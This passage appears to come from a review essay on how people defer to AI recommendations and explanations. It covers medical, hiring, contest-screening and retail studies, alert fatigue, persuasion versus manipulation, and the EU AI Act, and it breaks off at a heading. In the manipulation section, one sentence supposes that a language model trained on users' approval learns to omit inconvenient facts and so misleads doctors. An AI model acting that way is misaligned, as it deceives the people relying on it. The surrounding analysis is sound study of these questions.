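Seeing the AI's diagnosis first may still have made people defer to it more. Among lay people, the share who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI's diagnosis came first, but the increase was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other differences between participants. Among doctors, the increase was largest in the group given written explanations, at 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in clinicians' resistance to errors, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's.

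The recommendation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Each of the eight combinations of support and order had only about 19 doctors, so an increase of 19 points represents three or four people. Other research suggests the opposite. In the image-sorting experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who had to answer first followed the advice less and were less accurate. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of diagnostic software in which suggestions helped doctors more when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis. Answering first probably makes people reject some good advice as well as some wrong advice, so the better order depends on how accurate the AI is.

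### Formats of explanation for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues compared three ways for a language model to present a diagnosis. They asked 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. Each of the other three saw one type of GPT-4 response: a brief answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning behind one diagnosis.

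The instruction affected the accuracy of GPT-4's answers as well as their presentation. For a woman whose eye melanoma had spread, the step-by-step version identified the melanoma, while the list started with metastatic carcinoma and did not include melanoma.

| Format | Average length | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 63 words | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
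| List of five | 209 words | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step by step | 189 words | 80% | 12.2 points |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also significantly more accurate. They scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the brief answer and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

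The figures on how often radiologists followed GPT-4 only partly support this. When its diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% with the brief answer, so the reasoning made them no better at rejecting errors. They did much worse with the list, giving its wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases. The paper suggests that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth possibility. But GPT-4 made mistakes on different patients in different formats, and the mistakes in the list may have been harder to spot.

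When GPT-4 was right and gave step-by-step reasoning, radiologists agreed with it in more than 90% of cases. They agreed about as often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) as when it did not (91%), which is hard to explain if they were checking each step. These rates don't measure how often radiologists changed their answers to match GPT-4's.

Part of the benefit came from better advice. The step-by-step version gave the right answer for one more patient in 20 than the brief version did. By a rough calculation, that difference could account for between 1 and 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

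The researchers tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning still did best after they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the patients for whom all three formats were equally right or wrong. For those patients, radiologists were right in 94.0% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the brief answer. Accuracy this high suggests that GPT-4 was right about most of these patients, so this analysis provides little evidence about how well radiologists catch its errors.

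The results seem to conflict with those of Xu and colleagues, whose doctors gained nothing extra from written explanations. One likely reason is that GPT-4V had to justify another model's diagnosis from a single image, while GPT-4 worked out its own diagnosis and could refer to facts in the patient's description. A radiologist can check a fact such as whether the patient was blind in one eye before the pain started, but a primary care doctor who reads that a rash looks typical of Lyme disease has to judge the same ambiguous image again.

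### Earlier experiments with professionals

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found that explanations had mixed effects on doctors. They gave 222 doctors written advice on chest X-rays, and on some X-rays a mark also showed where the problem was. The mark raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine and by 3.4 points among radiologists. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

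The title says non-specialists benefit, but the two increases are close enough that specialists may benefit nearly as much. Radiologists were also more accurate to begin with, so they had less room to improve. A more serious limitation is that all the advice was correct. Anything that made doctors follow it more often would have raised their accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the marks would also have led them to follow incorrect advice.

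In an experiment on prescribing, explanations did not detectably increase the AI's influence on doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. The doctors saw no advice for some patients. For others, they saw the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by a system called AI Clinician, or that suggested dose with a list of the factors behind it.

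When doctors saw the AI's suggestion, they chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml per hour from those chosen without advice. The difference was 85 ml per hour when they also saw the explanation. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with or without the explanation, so they may not have spent much time on it. Some commented that the factors in the explanations made little medical sense. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely, and more experienced doctors were about as likely to follow the AI as less experienced ones.

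There is no agreed correct dose for these patients, so the experiment measured the AI's influence but not whether it improved treatment. The explanation was also very simple, and Nagendran and colleagues point out that the suggestion alone may have persuaded everyone willing to follow the system.

Later that year, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a biased AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed the causes of breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right in 73% of cases. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with heat maps as explanations. A biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients because they were 80 or older, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations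 and by 9.1 points with them. The difference between these losses was not statistically significant.

Unlike Xu's doctors, these clinicians were usually right without help, so the experiment could show how much harm wrong advice did. The harm was substantial, and heat maps did not reliably prevent it.

Hiring experiments gave a similar result outside medicine. *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 people, who checked 16 CVs against a list of job requirements. Some participants received advice on which applicants were suitable, and it was correct for 12 of the 16. The researchers wrote all the advice but attributed it to a colleague or to recruiting software.

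Two of the experiments compared students with people who worked in human resources. The table shows how many CVs each group judged correctly.

| Participants | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Human resources employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

The employees were no better protected than the students. But they were also no better at the task without advice, so the experiment does not really compare experts with novices. They had worked in the field for only about three years on average, and much of what they knew about hiring may not have helped them check a CV against a fixed list in 45 seconds.

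The other three experiments tested explanations, but only on students. Coloured highlighting of important words did not significantly improve decisions, with or without a 60-second time limit. Bars showing how far an applicant met each requirement did not help either. This is surprising, because if all the bars were green but the software rejected the applicant, participants could easily see that something was wrong. Participants who saw the bars with wrong advice were more confident in their decisions than those who had no advice.

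### The same explanation, different clinicians

Averages can hide large differences between professionals. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. The participants did this first alone, then with an AI's estimate, and then with an explanation that compared parts of the image with images of fetuses of known age.

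The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the AI's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw explanations, but the further drop with explanations could easily be due to chance. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days. On average, clinicians moved about two-thirds of the way towards the AI's estimates (a weight of advice of 0.65), and explanations did not significantly change this.

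Individual responses varied widely. With explanations, one participant's rate of agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Two others agreed with every estimate whether or not they saw explanations. Some participants made larger errors with explanations than without them. One said the explanations had increased their trust and understanding, and another said they had "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

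Only participants' opinion of the explanations after using them predicted who benefited, and those who found them helpful had usually improved. Clinical experience, age and prior attitude to AI did not predict benefit. A designer therefore could not decide in advance who should see an explanation, though clinicians might be able to choose for themselves after trying them. With ten participants, the study could detect only very strong predictors. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice may explain some of the changes.

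Larger studies also find mixed responses. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were right in 79.9% of cases when they saw an AI's predictions and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The average improvement was significant, but 20 dermatologists got worse and 22 stayed the same, while 34 improved. Some of this variation must be luck, since even an explanation that helped everyone equally would not raise every doctor's score on a limited number of images.

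### When expertise protects people

Wrong advice can lower people's accuracy only in cases they would otherwise have got right. Measured this way, professionals did not do clearly better than novices. Accuracy fell by about 11 points among the hospital clinicians with a biased AI, about 12 among the human resources employees and about 11 among the students in the same hiring task. Xu's lay participants lost 15 to 21 points, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. Nagendran and colleagues cite an even worse result, in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

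Professionals seem most likely to reject a wrong recommendation when it conflicts with something they know well. The intensive care doctors in the simulated ward rejected most of the dangerous doses. A plausible mistake is harder to catch, and an explanation can make it seem more plausible by listing real features that fit the wrong diagnosis. For example, a doctor who isn't a dermatologist may know that asymmetry in a mole is a warning sign, but not that harmless moles can also be asymmetrical.

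Designers can therefore learn only so much from a user's profession. A cardiologist reading a skin image may need the same safeguards as a patient, and a specialist may need them for rare diseases. Designers would learn more by measuring how accurate people are on a particular kind of case without AI, and how often they keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

### What written cases leave out

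Nearly all of these professionals judged written cases or images, not patients. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their doctors could not examine the patient or see a medical history, which may partly explain why so few of the doctors' unaided diagnoses were right. An examination or a medical history could also help doctors reject wrong advice. For example, a doctor who learns that a patient recently hiked in an area with ticks has a reason independent of the AI and its explanation to suspect Lyme disease.

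Doctors treating a patient also get feedback that they can't get from a single decision about a written case. An intensive care doctor can give some fluid, watch the patient's blood pressure and change the dose. The doctor may follow a doubtful suggestion cautiously and correct it within the hour. In the prescribing experiment, doctors had to settle on one number.

Other omissions probably make the experimental results look better than they would be in practice. Participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and they could concentrate on one case at a time. In a working hospital, doctors also have to deal with other patients and alerts, so they may have less time to read or question the explanation for a recommendation.

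Experimenters also choose how often diseases and errors occur. Half of the moles that Xu's lay participants saw were melanomas, whereas most moles that people photograph at home are harmless. The AI was also wrong often, in two of 12 cases. If a system is wrong only once in several hundred cases, a doctor may use it for weeks without seeing a mistake and stop looking for one. An experiment with 12 or 20 cases can't show whether expertise still protects people after that much use.

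## Evidence from organisations that use AI recommendations

Researchers have also studied people who use AI recommendations to screen real contest entries, send stock to shops and set prices. Hospitals have long experience with automatic alerts. These settings are closer to ordinary work than written test cases, but it is often harder to tell whether a recommendation was right.

### Screening entries to an innovation contest

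MIT Solve, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, holds yearly contests for projects with a social purpose. Its staff reject about half of the entries in a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help with this step. They asked 228 people to screen 48 entries drawn at random from the 531 submitted to a 2024 contest on fair access to healthcare.

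An entry had to meet five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the project had at least reached the prototype stage. The other two were matters of opinion: whether the entry was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4 rated each entry's chance of meeting each criterion, using examples of MIT Solve's past decisions. The researchers treated a rating below 75% as a fail, so only 20 of the 48 entries were recommended to advance. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with the recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. A timer allowed two and a half minutes per entry.

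Of the 228 screeners, 72 were staff, judges or affiliates of MIT Solve. The other 156 were students or recent graduates, including 113 undergraduates who took part for course credit. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) and Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* wrongly describe all 228 as experienced evaluators.

The table shows how often screeners' decisions matched GPT-4's verdict. Screeners in the first column never saw the verdict, so their figures show how often people would have agreed with it anyway.

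| GPT-4's verdict | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

The recommendation alone had a large effect in all three rows. The rationale increased compliance further only when GPT-4 rejected an entry on a matter of opinion (p = .006). Experts were as susceptible to this as the students.

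One likely reason is that screeners could check whether an entry included a prototype, but had no similar way to check whether it was "good enough". They may also not have read the rationales closely. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words for each criterion, so reading all five rationales would take around four minutes at an ordinary pace, longer than the timer allowed for the whole decision.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks for most of the screeners. When GPT-4 rejected an entry on factual grounds and gave a rationale, people who clicked more were more likely to overrule it. The researchers see this as a sign of closer scrutiny. But they did not control how much people clicked, so people who already disagreed with GPT-4 may have clicked more while looking for reasons to advance the entry.

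### Whether the rationales made decisions worse

Lane and colleagues have published several versions of the study, which differ on how good the decisions were. In the first, outside judges gave higher ratings to the entries chosen by people who saw only the recommendation than to those chosen by people who had no AI or who also saw the rationale. The conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions by the same 228 screeners, reports that they made better decisions with either kind of AI help than without AI, and that adding the rationale brought no further improvement.

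The 2026 revision compares screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. According to Wright, it found that the recommendation improved decisions when shown alone but not when shown with a rationale. The rationale led screeners to reject more entries that the experts would have advanced. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, add that this effect was strongest for borderline entries and that people who saw rationales examined the entries less.

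In all three versions, the rationale raised compliance without improving decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved. It is less certain whether the rationale also cancelled the benefit of the recommendation. It is also less certain that people checked less, because in the first version screeners spent about the same time on each entry in all conditions, and the difference in clicks was not statistically significant (p = .09).

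The result also depends on how reliable the four experts are. If each expert independently reached the better verdict 75% of the time, they would split two against two on about ten of the 48 entries, and a majority would be wrong on two or three more. Most of these would probably be borderline entries, where the rationale had its strongest effect.

Random mistakes by the panel would make the comparison less precise without favouring either kind of AI help, but the panel's strictness matters more. Screeners advanced 68% of entries without AI, 62% with the recommendation alone and 57% with the rationale. If the experts were lenient, any influence that made people reject more entries would eventually look harmful, whereas under a stricter panel the same behaviour could have looked like an improvement. MIT Solve wanted to reject more than half of the entries, so GPT-4's verdicts were closer to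 what it needed than the screeners' usual decisions were.

The comparison with experts may also be partly circular. GPT-4 worked from MIT Solve's past decisions. If the experts shared the standards behind those decisions, following GPT-4 would bring screeners closer to the experts even if the standards were poor. Neither the panel nor the outside judges could know which projects would succeed. A "wrongly rejected" entry is one that four people liked, and nobody can observe what a rejected project would have achieved with MIT Solve's support.

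De Freitas and colleagues nevertheless advise organisations to withhold rationales when screening ideas. This is reasonable where wrongly rejecting an idea is worse than wrongly accepting one, as is often the case with unusual ideas. In fraud checks, where missing a bad case is more serious, Okoone reports that the researchers think a push towards caution could be useful. But the advice to withhold rationales comes from one experiment with one model and a short time limit. A screener with 20 minutes might use a rationale to find the relevant passage in the entry.

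MIT Solve has since put a screening tool into regular use. *Did AI Get It Right?* explains that the tool sorts entries into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review", and that staff decide the "To Review" entries. *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* puts the 2025 workload at more than 2,900 applications, or over 190 hours of manual review, and reports that the tool halved screening time without lowering quality. That workload works out at about four minutes per application, so the experiment's time limit was short but realistic. The tool saves staff work on clear cases but leaves them the borderline ones, on which rationales swayed screeners most.

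### Overriding a rule that one understands

Staff can learn the rule behind all of a system's recommendations, as well as the reasons for a single one. At a large multinational fashion company, learning the rule seems to have made employees follow the system less. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees who decided how many products to send to each shop. They compared two systems that performed about equally well, one that employees could understand and one that they could not.

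When employees felt very uncertain about what to send, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque system and made better decisions with it. DeStefano and colleagues then held 31 interviews with 14 people, including ten who made these decisions, to find out why.

The first proposed explanation is overconfident troubleshooting. People who can see how a rule works think they understand the whole process better than they do, and correct the rule where it seems wrong. For example, an employee who knows that the system relies on recent sales may remember a rainy weekend and send extra coats. The reason is sensible, but the employee may overestimate how much the rain mattered. With an opaque system, employees can't see a particular step to correct.

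The second explanation, which DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing, is that respected coworkers helped develop and test the algorithm. Employees who could not judge the opaque system could still rely on the opinion of people who knew the job. On the two-route account, the coworkers' involvement is a cue, but it may be a good one if they tested the system properly. Hiding the rule may therefore not be enough to raise compliance. A company that installed an opaque system without involving respected staff might find that nobody used it.

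Interviews can suggest such explanations but not confirm them, because people often don't know why they rejected a recommendation. Participants in Altintas and colleagues' simulated bread shop also followed the algorithm less after seeing how it calculated its orders, which provides some independent support. But that drop was, if anything, larger when demand was steady, while the fashion employees favoured the opaque system when they felt most uncertain. The two results need not conflict, because feeling uncertain is different from facing erratic demand.

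At Zalando, a large online fashion retailer, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that blocking employees from overriding the system's recommendations raised profits on average. Staff may still have good reasons to override a system, such as local knowledge that it lacks. The harm from overrides varied between products and was smaller for those where the researchers had predicted better results from the employee's change. A company could therefore block overrides only where they are likely to do the most damage, though staff could then no longer refuse the system's recommendations in those cases, which would make them instructions.

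Information about results may increase compliance more than information about the rule. IESE Insight, a publication of the Spanish business school IESE, describes how managers at the fashion chain Zara used a pricing tool during seven sales campaigns. When Zara showed managers how much revenue their decisions had brought in, and made these figures easier to interpret, the managers who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more. In the bread shop, compliance was also highest among participants who saw the algorithm's profits beside their own. Such feedback can show people that their corrections cost money, which a description of the rule cannot do.

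### Too many recommendations

The Zara managers were also more likely to depart from the tool's advice when they had too many price recommendations to check. This overload differs from that caused by a long explanation, because each recommendation may be short but together they take more attention than a person has.

Hospitals call the problem alert fatigue. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug combinations, mostly using fixed rules rather than machine learning. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

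Doctors can override most alerts without ignoring any good advice. Suppose a program watches 1,000 patients, of whom 20 are about to get worse. It correctly warns about 16 of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the other 980, which is 49 patients. Doctors who responded perfectly would dismiss 49 of the 65 alerts, or about 75%. The danger is that after dismissing so many false alarms, they also dismiss some of the 16 correct warnings.

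In 2017, Jessica Ancker and colleagues used the records of 112 American primary care clinicians to examine whether the number of alerts or their repetition made clinicians less likely to accept them. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference.

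If the 30% drop applied with each additional reminder in a visit, a second reminder would raise the total number accepted by 40%, a third would add only a little, and a fourth would lower the total. The total would then follow an inverted U as the number of reminders grew, a pattern that experiments on the length of explanations have mostly failed to find. But Ancker and colleagues did not assign reminders at random. Patients with several illnesses trigger more reminders, and their doctors may have had good reasons to deal with something else first.

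Doctors may accept more alerts when software interrupts them less often. In 2009, Marilyn Paterno and colleagues compared two American teaching hospitals whose software used the same information on drug interactions. One interrupted doctors for every interaction, while the other sorted interactions by severity and showed the mildest without interrupting. Doctors at the second hospital accepted 29% of alerts about moderately serious interactions, compared with 10% at the first. They also accepted all of the most serious alerts, compared with 34% at the first, but the software did not let them proceed with those prescriptions, so this is not evidence of compliance. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from fewer interruptions.

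AI may produce better alerts than fixed rules, and designers can attach an explanation to each one. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care whether they would want alerts like these. The clinicians saw a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will get worse. In two scenarios the prediction was correct, but two methods of explaining it differed on which measurements had mattered.

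The disagreement did not worry them much. They would examine the patient anyway, and several said they would take an accurate warning seriously even if its explanation was poor. They were more concerned about false alarms, which they expected to destroy trust and cause fatigue. Seven asked for explanations that were short, simple and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the system was. They thought explanations would be most useful to junior staff and in complicated cases. One senior doctor would trust such a system to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

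Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it work. This is plausible, but the clinicians they interviewed were describing what they expected. None of the 14 had used an AI alert system at work, and three still charted observations on paper. Every prediction they saw was correct, so the study can't show how they would respond to a false alarm with a convincing explanation. The clinicians wanted explanations to be optional, which fits what Ancker and colleagues found, because an explanation that opens only on request adds nothing to read when alerts are frequent.

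### Why workplaces and laboratories may differ

The workplace and laboratory studies had similar results on several points. At MIT Solve, written reasons made people more likely to follow the AI's recommendations but did not improve their decisions. GPT-4o's plain explanations had much the same effect in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. MIT Solve's own experts were no less susceptible to this effect than students, a result similar to that for the human resources employees who checked CVs.

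Rationales at MIT Solve worked only for some rejections, whereas GPT-5.1's explanations in the used-car experiment led people to follow more correct advice and slightly improved their decisions. The used-car participants were paid to judge a price, and neither answer was the safe choice. For a contest screener, rejecting an entry is safer because it ends the review, while advancing a poor one wastes a colleague's time.

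Selection may explain other differences. Participants in an experiment have to respond to every recommendation, but employees choose when to intervene, and companies choose where to install a system. If staff intervene mainly in difficult cases, their decisions will look worse than the algorithm's even if every intervention helped. Studies that only compare accepted recommendations with rejected ones have this problem, but the Zalando experiments avoid it by blocking interventions that employees had already proposed.

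Habit is harder to assess, because even the MIT Solve screeners saw at most 30 entries in a single session. In a field experiment by the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, recruiters who had a more accurate AI made less effort and assessed applications less accurately than those who had a weaker one. People can thus stop checking because they expect the system to be right, even without months of practice. Ancker and colleagues did not find the steady decline in responses to newly introduced reminders that one would expect if clinicians simply grew used to them.

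Employees who will have to answer for a mistake have a reason to check AI recommendations. However, Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which better AI makes it more expensive for employers to motivate checking. As the cost-benefit account implies, checking is worth less when mistakes are rarer, so the employer has to offer a larger reward for each one caught.

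An employee who fears blame may also follow the AI because its advice is on record. One doctor interviewed by Rahman and colleagues expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, since people trust written data more than a colleague's intuition. A written rationale would strengthen this effect, because employees can cite it later if they follow the advice but have to supply their own argument if they reject it.

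## User autonomy: arguments, law and tested safeguards

A designer who gets people to follow more recommendations influences how they decide. People disagree about whether this respects users' autonomy (their ability to decide for their own reasons), even when the advice is accurate.

### Serving users or steering them

Those who favour raising compliance point to what people lose by ignoring good advice. Most participants in the simulated bread shop would have earned more by always following the algorithm, and a patient may die if a doctor ignores a correct warning. People who ask for advice usually want a good result, so on this view a designer who helps them get one serves them. Giving reasons, unlike giving a bare instruction, also treats people as able to judge for themselves.

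People affected by automated decisions often see explanations this way. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), participants described explanations as a sign of respect and a way to detect errors or discrimination, and one pointed out that a person needs an explanation to appeal. But they were discussing decisions that others make about them, so the point about appeals doesn't apply to someone who can simply reject a recommendation.

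Critics judge an explanation by how the designer chose it. Suppose a company tests two texts for the same advice to remove a mole. Doctors follow the advice in 74% of cases with the first text and 81% with the second, so the company keeps the second without asking why it works. That text may mention a sign that doctors had overlooked, or it may just sound more certain. Critics object that the company has treated the doctors as targets, which they consider wrong even if every mole needs removing. They also worry that a text chosen this way will persuade doctors just as well when the program is wrong, as written explanations did with Xu and colleagues' lay participants.

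A designer can address the practical worry by including both right and wrong recommendations in the test and keeping the text that best helps doctors tell them apart. The two sides would still disagree when people do better with less information. In the bread shop, where a full explanation of the algorithm lowered compliance, a designer who cares only about results would hide the calculation, while one who puts autonomy first would show it and accept some losses. Showing it is easier to defend when the users bear those losses themselves than when someone else does, such as a doctor's patient.

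### Persuasion and manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. They count damage to a person's decision-making as a harm in itself, so manipulation can be harmful even when the advice is good.

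Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, put more weight on whether the influence is hidden. They define manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Persuasion is open, so the person can see the attempt and weigh the reasons.

An explanation that is true but one-sided is a hard case for both definitions. Suppose a mole is wide and has an uneven border, which are reasons to remove it, but its colour is even, which is a reason not to. The program recommends removal and mentions only the width and the border. Both facts are true and relevant, as rational persuasion requires, but leaving out the colour makes the case for removal look stronger than it is.

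On Susser and colleagues' account, much depends on whether the doctor knows that the explanation is one-sided. A jury knows that a lawyer's closing speech is one-sided and expects to hear from the other side. If the screen is headed "Arguments for removal", the doctor can look for arguments against removal. If it is headed "How the program assessed this mole", she will probably assume that it covers everything important, and the omission influences her because she doesn't notice it.

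Omission alone doesn't make an explanation manipulative, because a complete account of the program's calculation would be unreadable. The reason for the omission matters more. A designer who leaves out a factor that barely affected the result saves the doctor time, but one who leaves out the colour because doctors who see it disagree with the program more often is withholding a fact that would change their minds. A practical test is whether the explanation would still persuade the doctor if she knew why the designer had left something out.

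This test is harder to apply when nobody decided to leave the fact out. A language model trained on users' approval may learn to omit inconvenient facts without any designer intending it, but the doctor is still misled. A definition based on how the influence works, like that of El-Sayed and colleagues, can cover this case because it doesn't require intent. Such a definition also explains why a rule against false statements is not enough, as Costello and colleagues' instruction to be accurate showed.

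### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has three provisions relevant to this dispute. Amendments published in July 2026 changed some of their starting dates. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

| Provision | Content | In application? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | Yes, since 2 February 2025 |
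| Article 14 | Requires that people can oversee and override high-risk systems | No, starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Article 86 | Gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with unclear effect |

The ban in Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For the ban to apply, the techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

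The ban therefore doesn't cover an explanation that manipulates people into a harmless or beneficial choice, although critics of compliance-driven design object to that too. A one-sided explanation of good advice is probably legal under this article for the same reason. A chatbot that promotes the worse of two index funds, as in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, comes closer to violating the ban. But a regulator would have to show that the bank's technique was manipulative or deceptive and that customers' losses were significant, and slightly higher fees might not qualify as significant.

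Article 5 also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, even if no one is deceived. This ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not include lack of knowledge, although people who knew little about a subject were often the easiest to sway in the experiments.

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their output, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on the systems too much. A doctor or loan officer with these abilities can still accept a wrong recommendation, so whether the rule improves decisions depends on how well particular safeguards work.

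Article 14 starts to apply in December 2027 to systems on the Act's own list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. It starts to apply in August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, which can include medical devices such as a mole-checking program. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards, as only one had appeared by then.

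According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the relevant date stays exempt from the rule until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Much of the advice that researchers have tested falls outside Article 14, because recommending films, clothes or investment funds is not on the list of high-risk uses.

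Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets people adversely affected by a decision ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. It covers only decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of a listed high-risk system. The right belongs to the person affected by the decision, such as a rejected borrower, and not to the person who received the AI's recommendation, such as the loan officer.

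It is unclear whether borrowers can use this right yet, and only regulators or courts can settle the question. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that they kept the general starting date of 2 August 2026. A borrower could argue that credit scoring is on the list and that the right already exists. But the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed rules, so the bank could reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also favours the bank, because it covers nearly the whole Act and not just the postponed rules.

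### Letting users change the recommendation

One way to give users more control is to let them adjust a recommendation instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The idea goes back to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which reported that people used an imperfect algorithm's forecasts much more often when they could modify them. People's own forecasts also became more accurate, because the algorithm was better at forecasting than they were. How much they could change the algorithm's forecasts made little difference, so people seemed to want some control but not necessarily much.

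Westphal, Vössing and colleagues found a similar effect in three experiments, reported in *Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (2023). People who could adjust the system's recommendations trusted it more, felt they understood it better and complied more. Explanations helped people retrace the system's reasoning but also made the task more complex, and their usefulness depended on a person's ability to handle complex tasks. Westphal and colleagues warn that explanations can reduce compliance if they don't suit the user. Herm found the opposite, perhaps because an outline on an X-ray takes less work to use than a chain of reasoning.

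These results leave open how much control the users really had. Suppose a system predicts that a student will score 60 out of 100, and a teacher would have said 40. If the system allows changes of up to 5 points, the teacher can go no lower than 55, even if she is sure that the prediction is wrong. In general, when the permitted change is smaller than the disagreement,

lowest possible weight of advice = 1 − permitted change ÷ size of disagreement

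With a limit of 5 points, the teacher's weight of advice is at least 1 − 5 ÷ 20 = 0.75, so the designer has guaranteed the system at least three-quarters of the influence. With a limit of 2 points, the minimum is 0.9. If people feel about equally in control under both limits, that feeling would be a poor measure of their actual influence. This would also be a problem for Margondai and Mouloua's model.

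A limit on changes can still serve users by keeping their mistakes small if the system is usually better than they are. But it also stops them from using decisive information that the system lacks. A teacher who knows that a student has just broken an arm and can't write needs to change the prediction by much more than 5 points. To comply with Article 14, a high-risk system would have to let people disregard the recommendation altogether, so a limited adjustment would not be enough.

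An adjustable recommendation can also be a form of persuasive design, since a company could add a slider only because it raises compliance. Higher compliance alone doesn't show that users have gained control, because the mere feeling of control could also raise it. To test whether the control is real, experimenters should include wrong recommendations and check whether users make larger changes to those than to correct ones.

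### Making users think first or doubt

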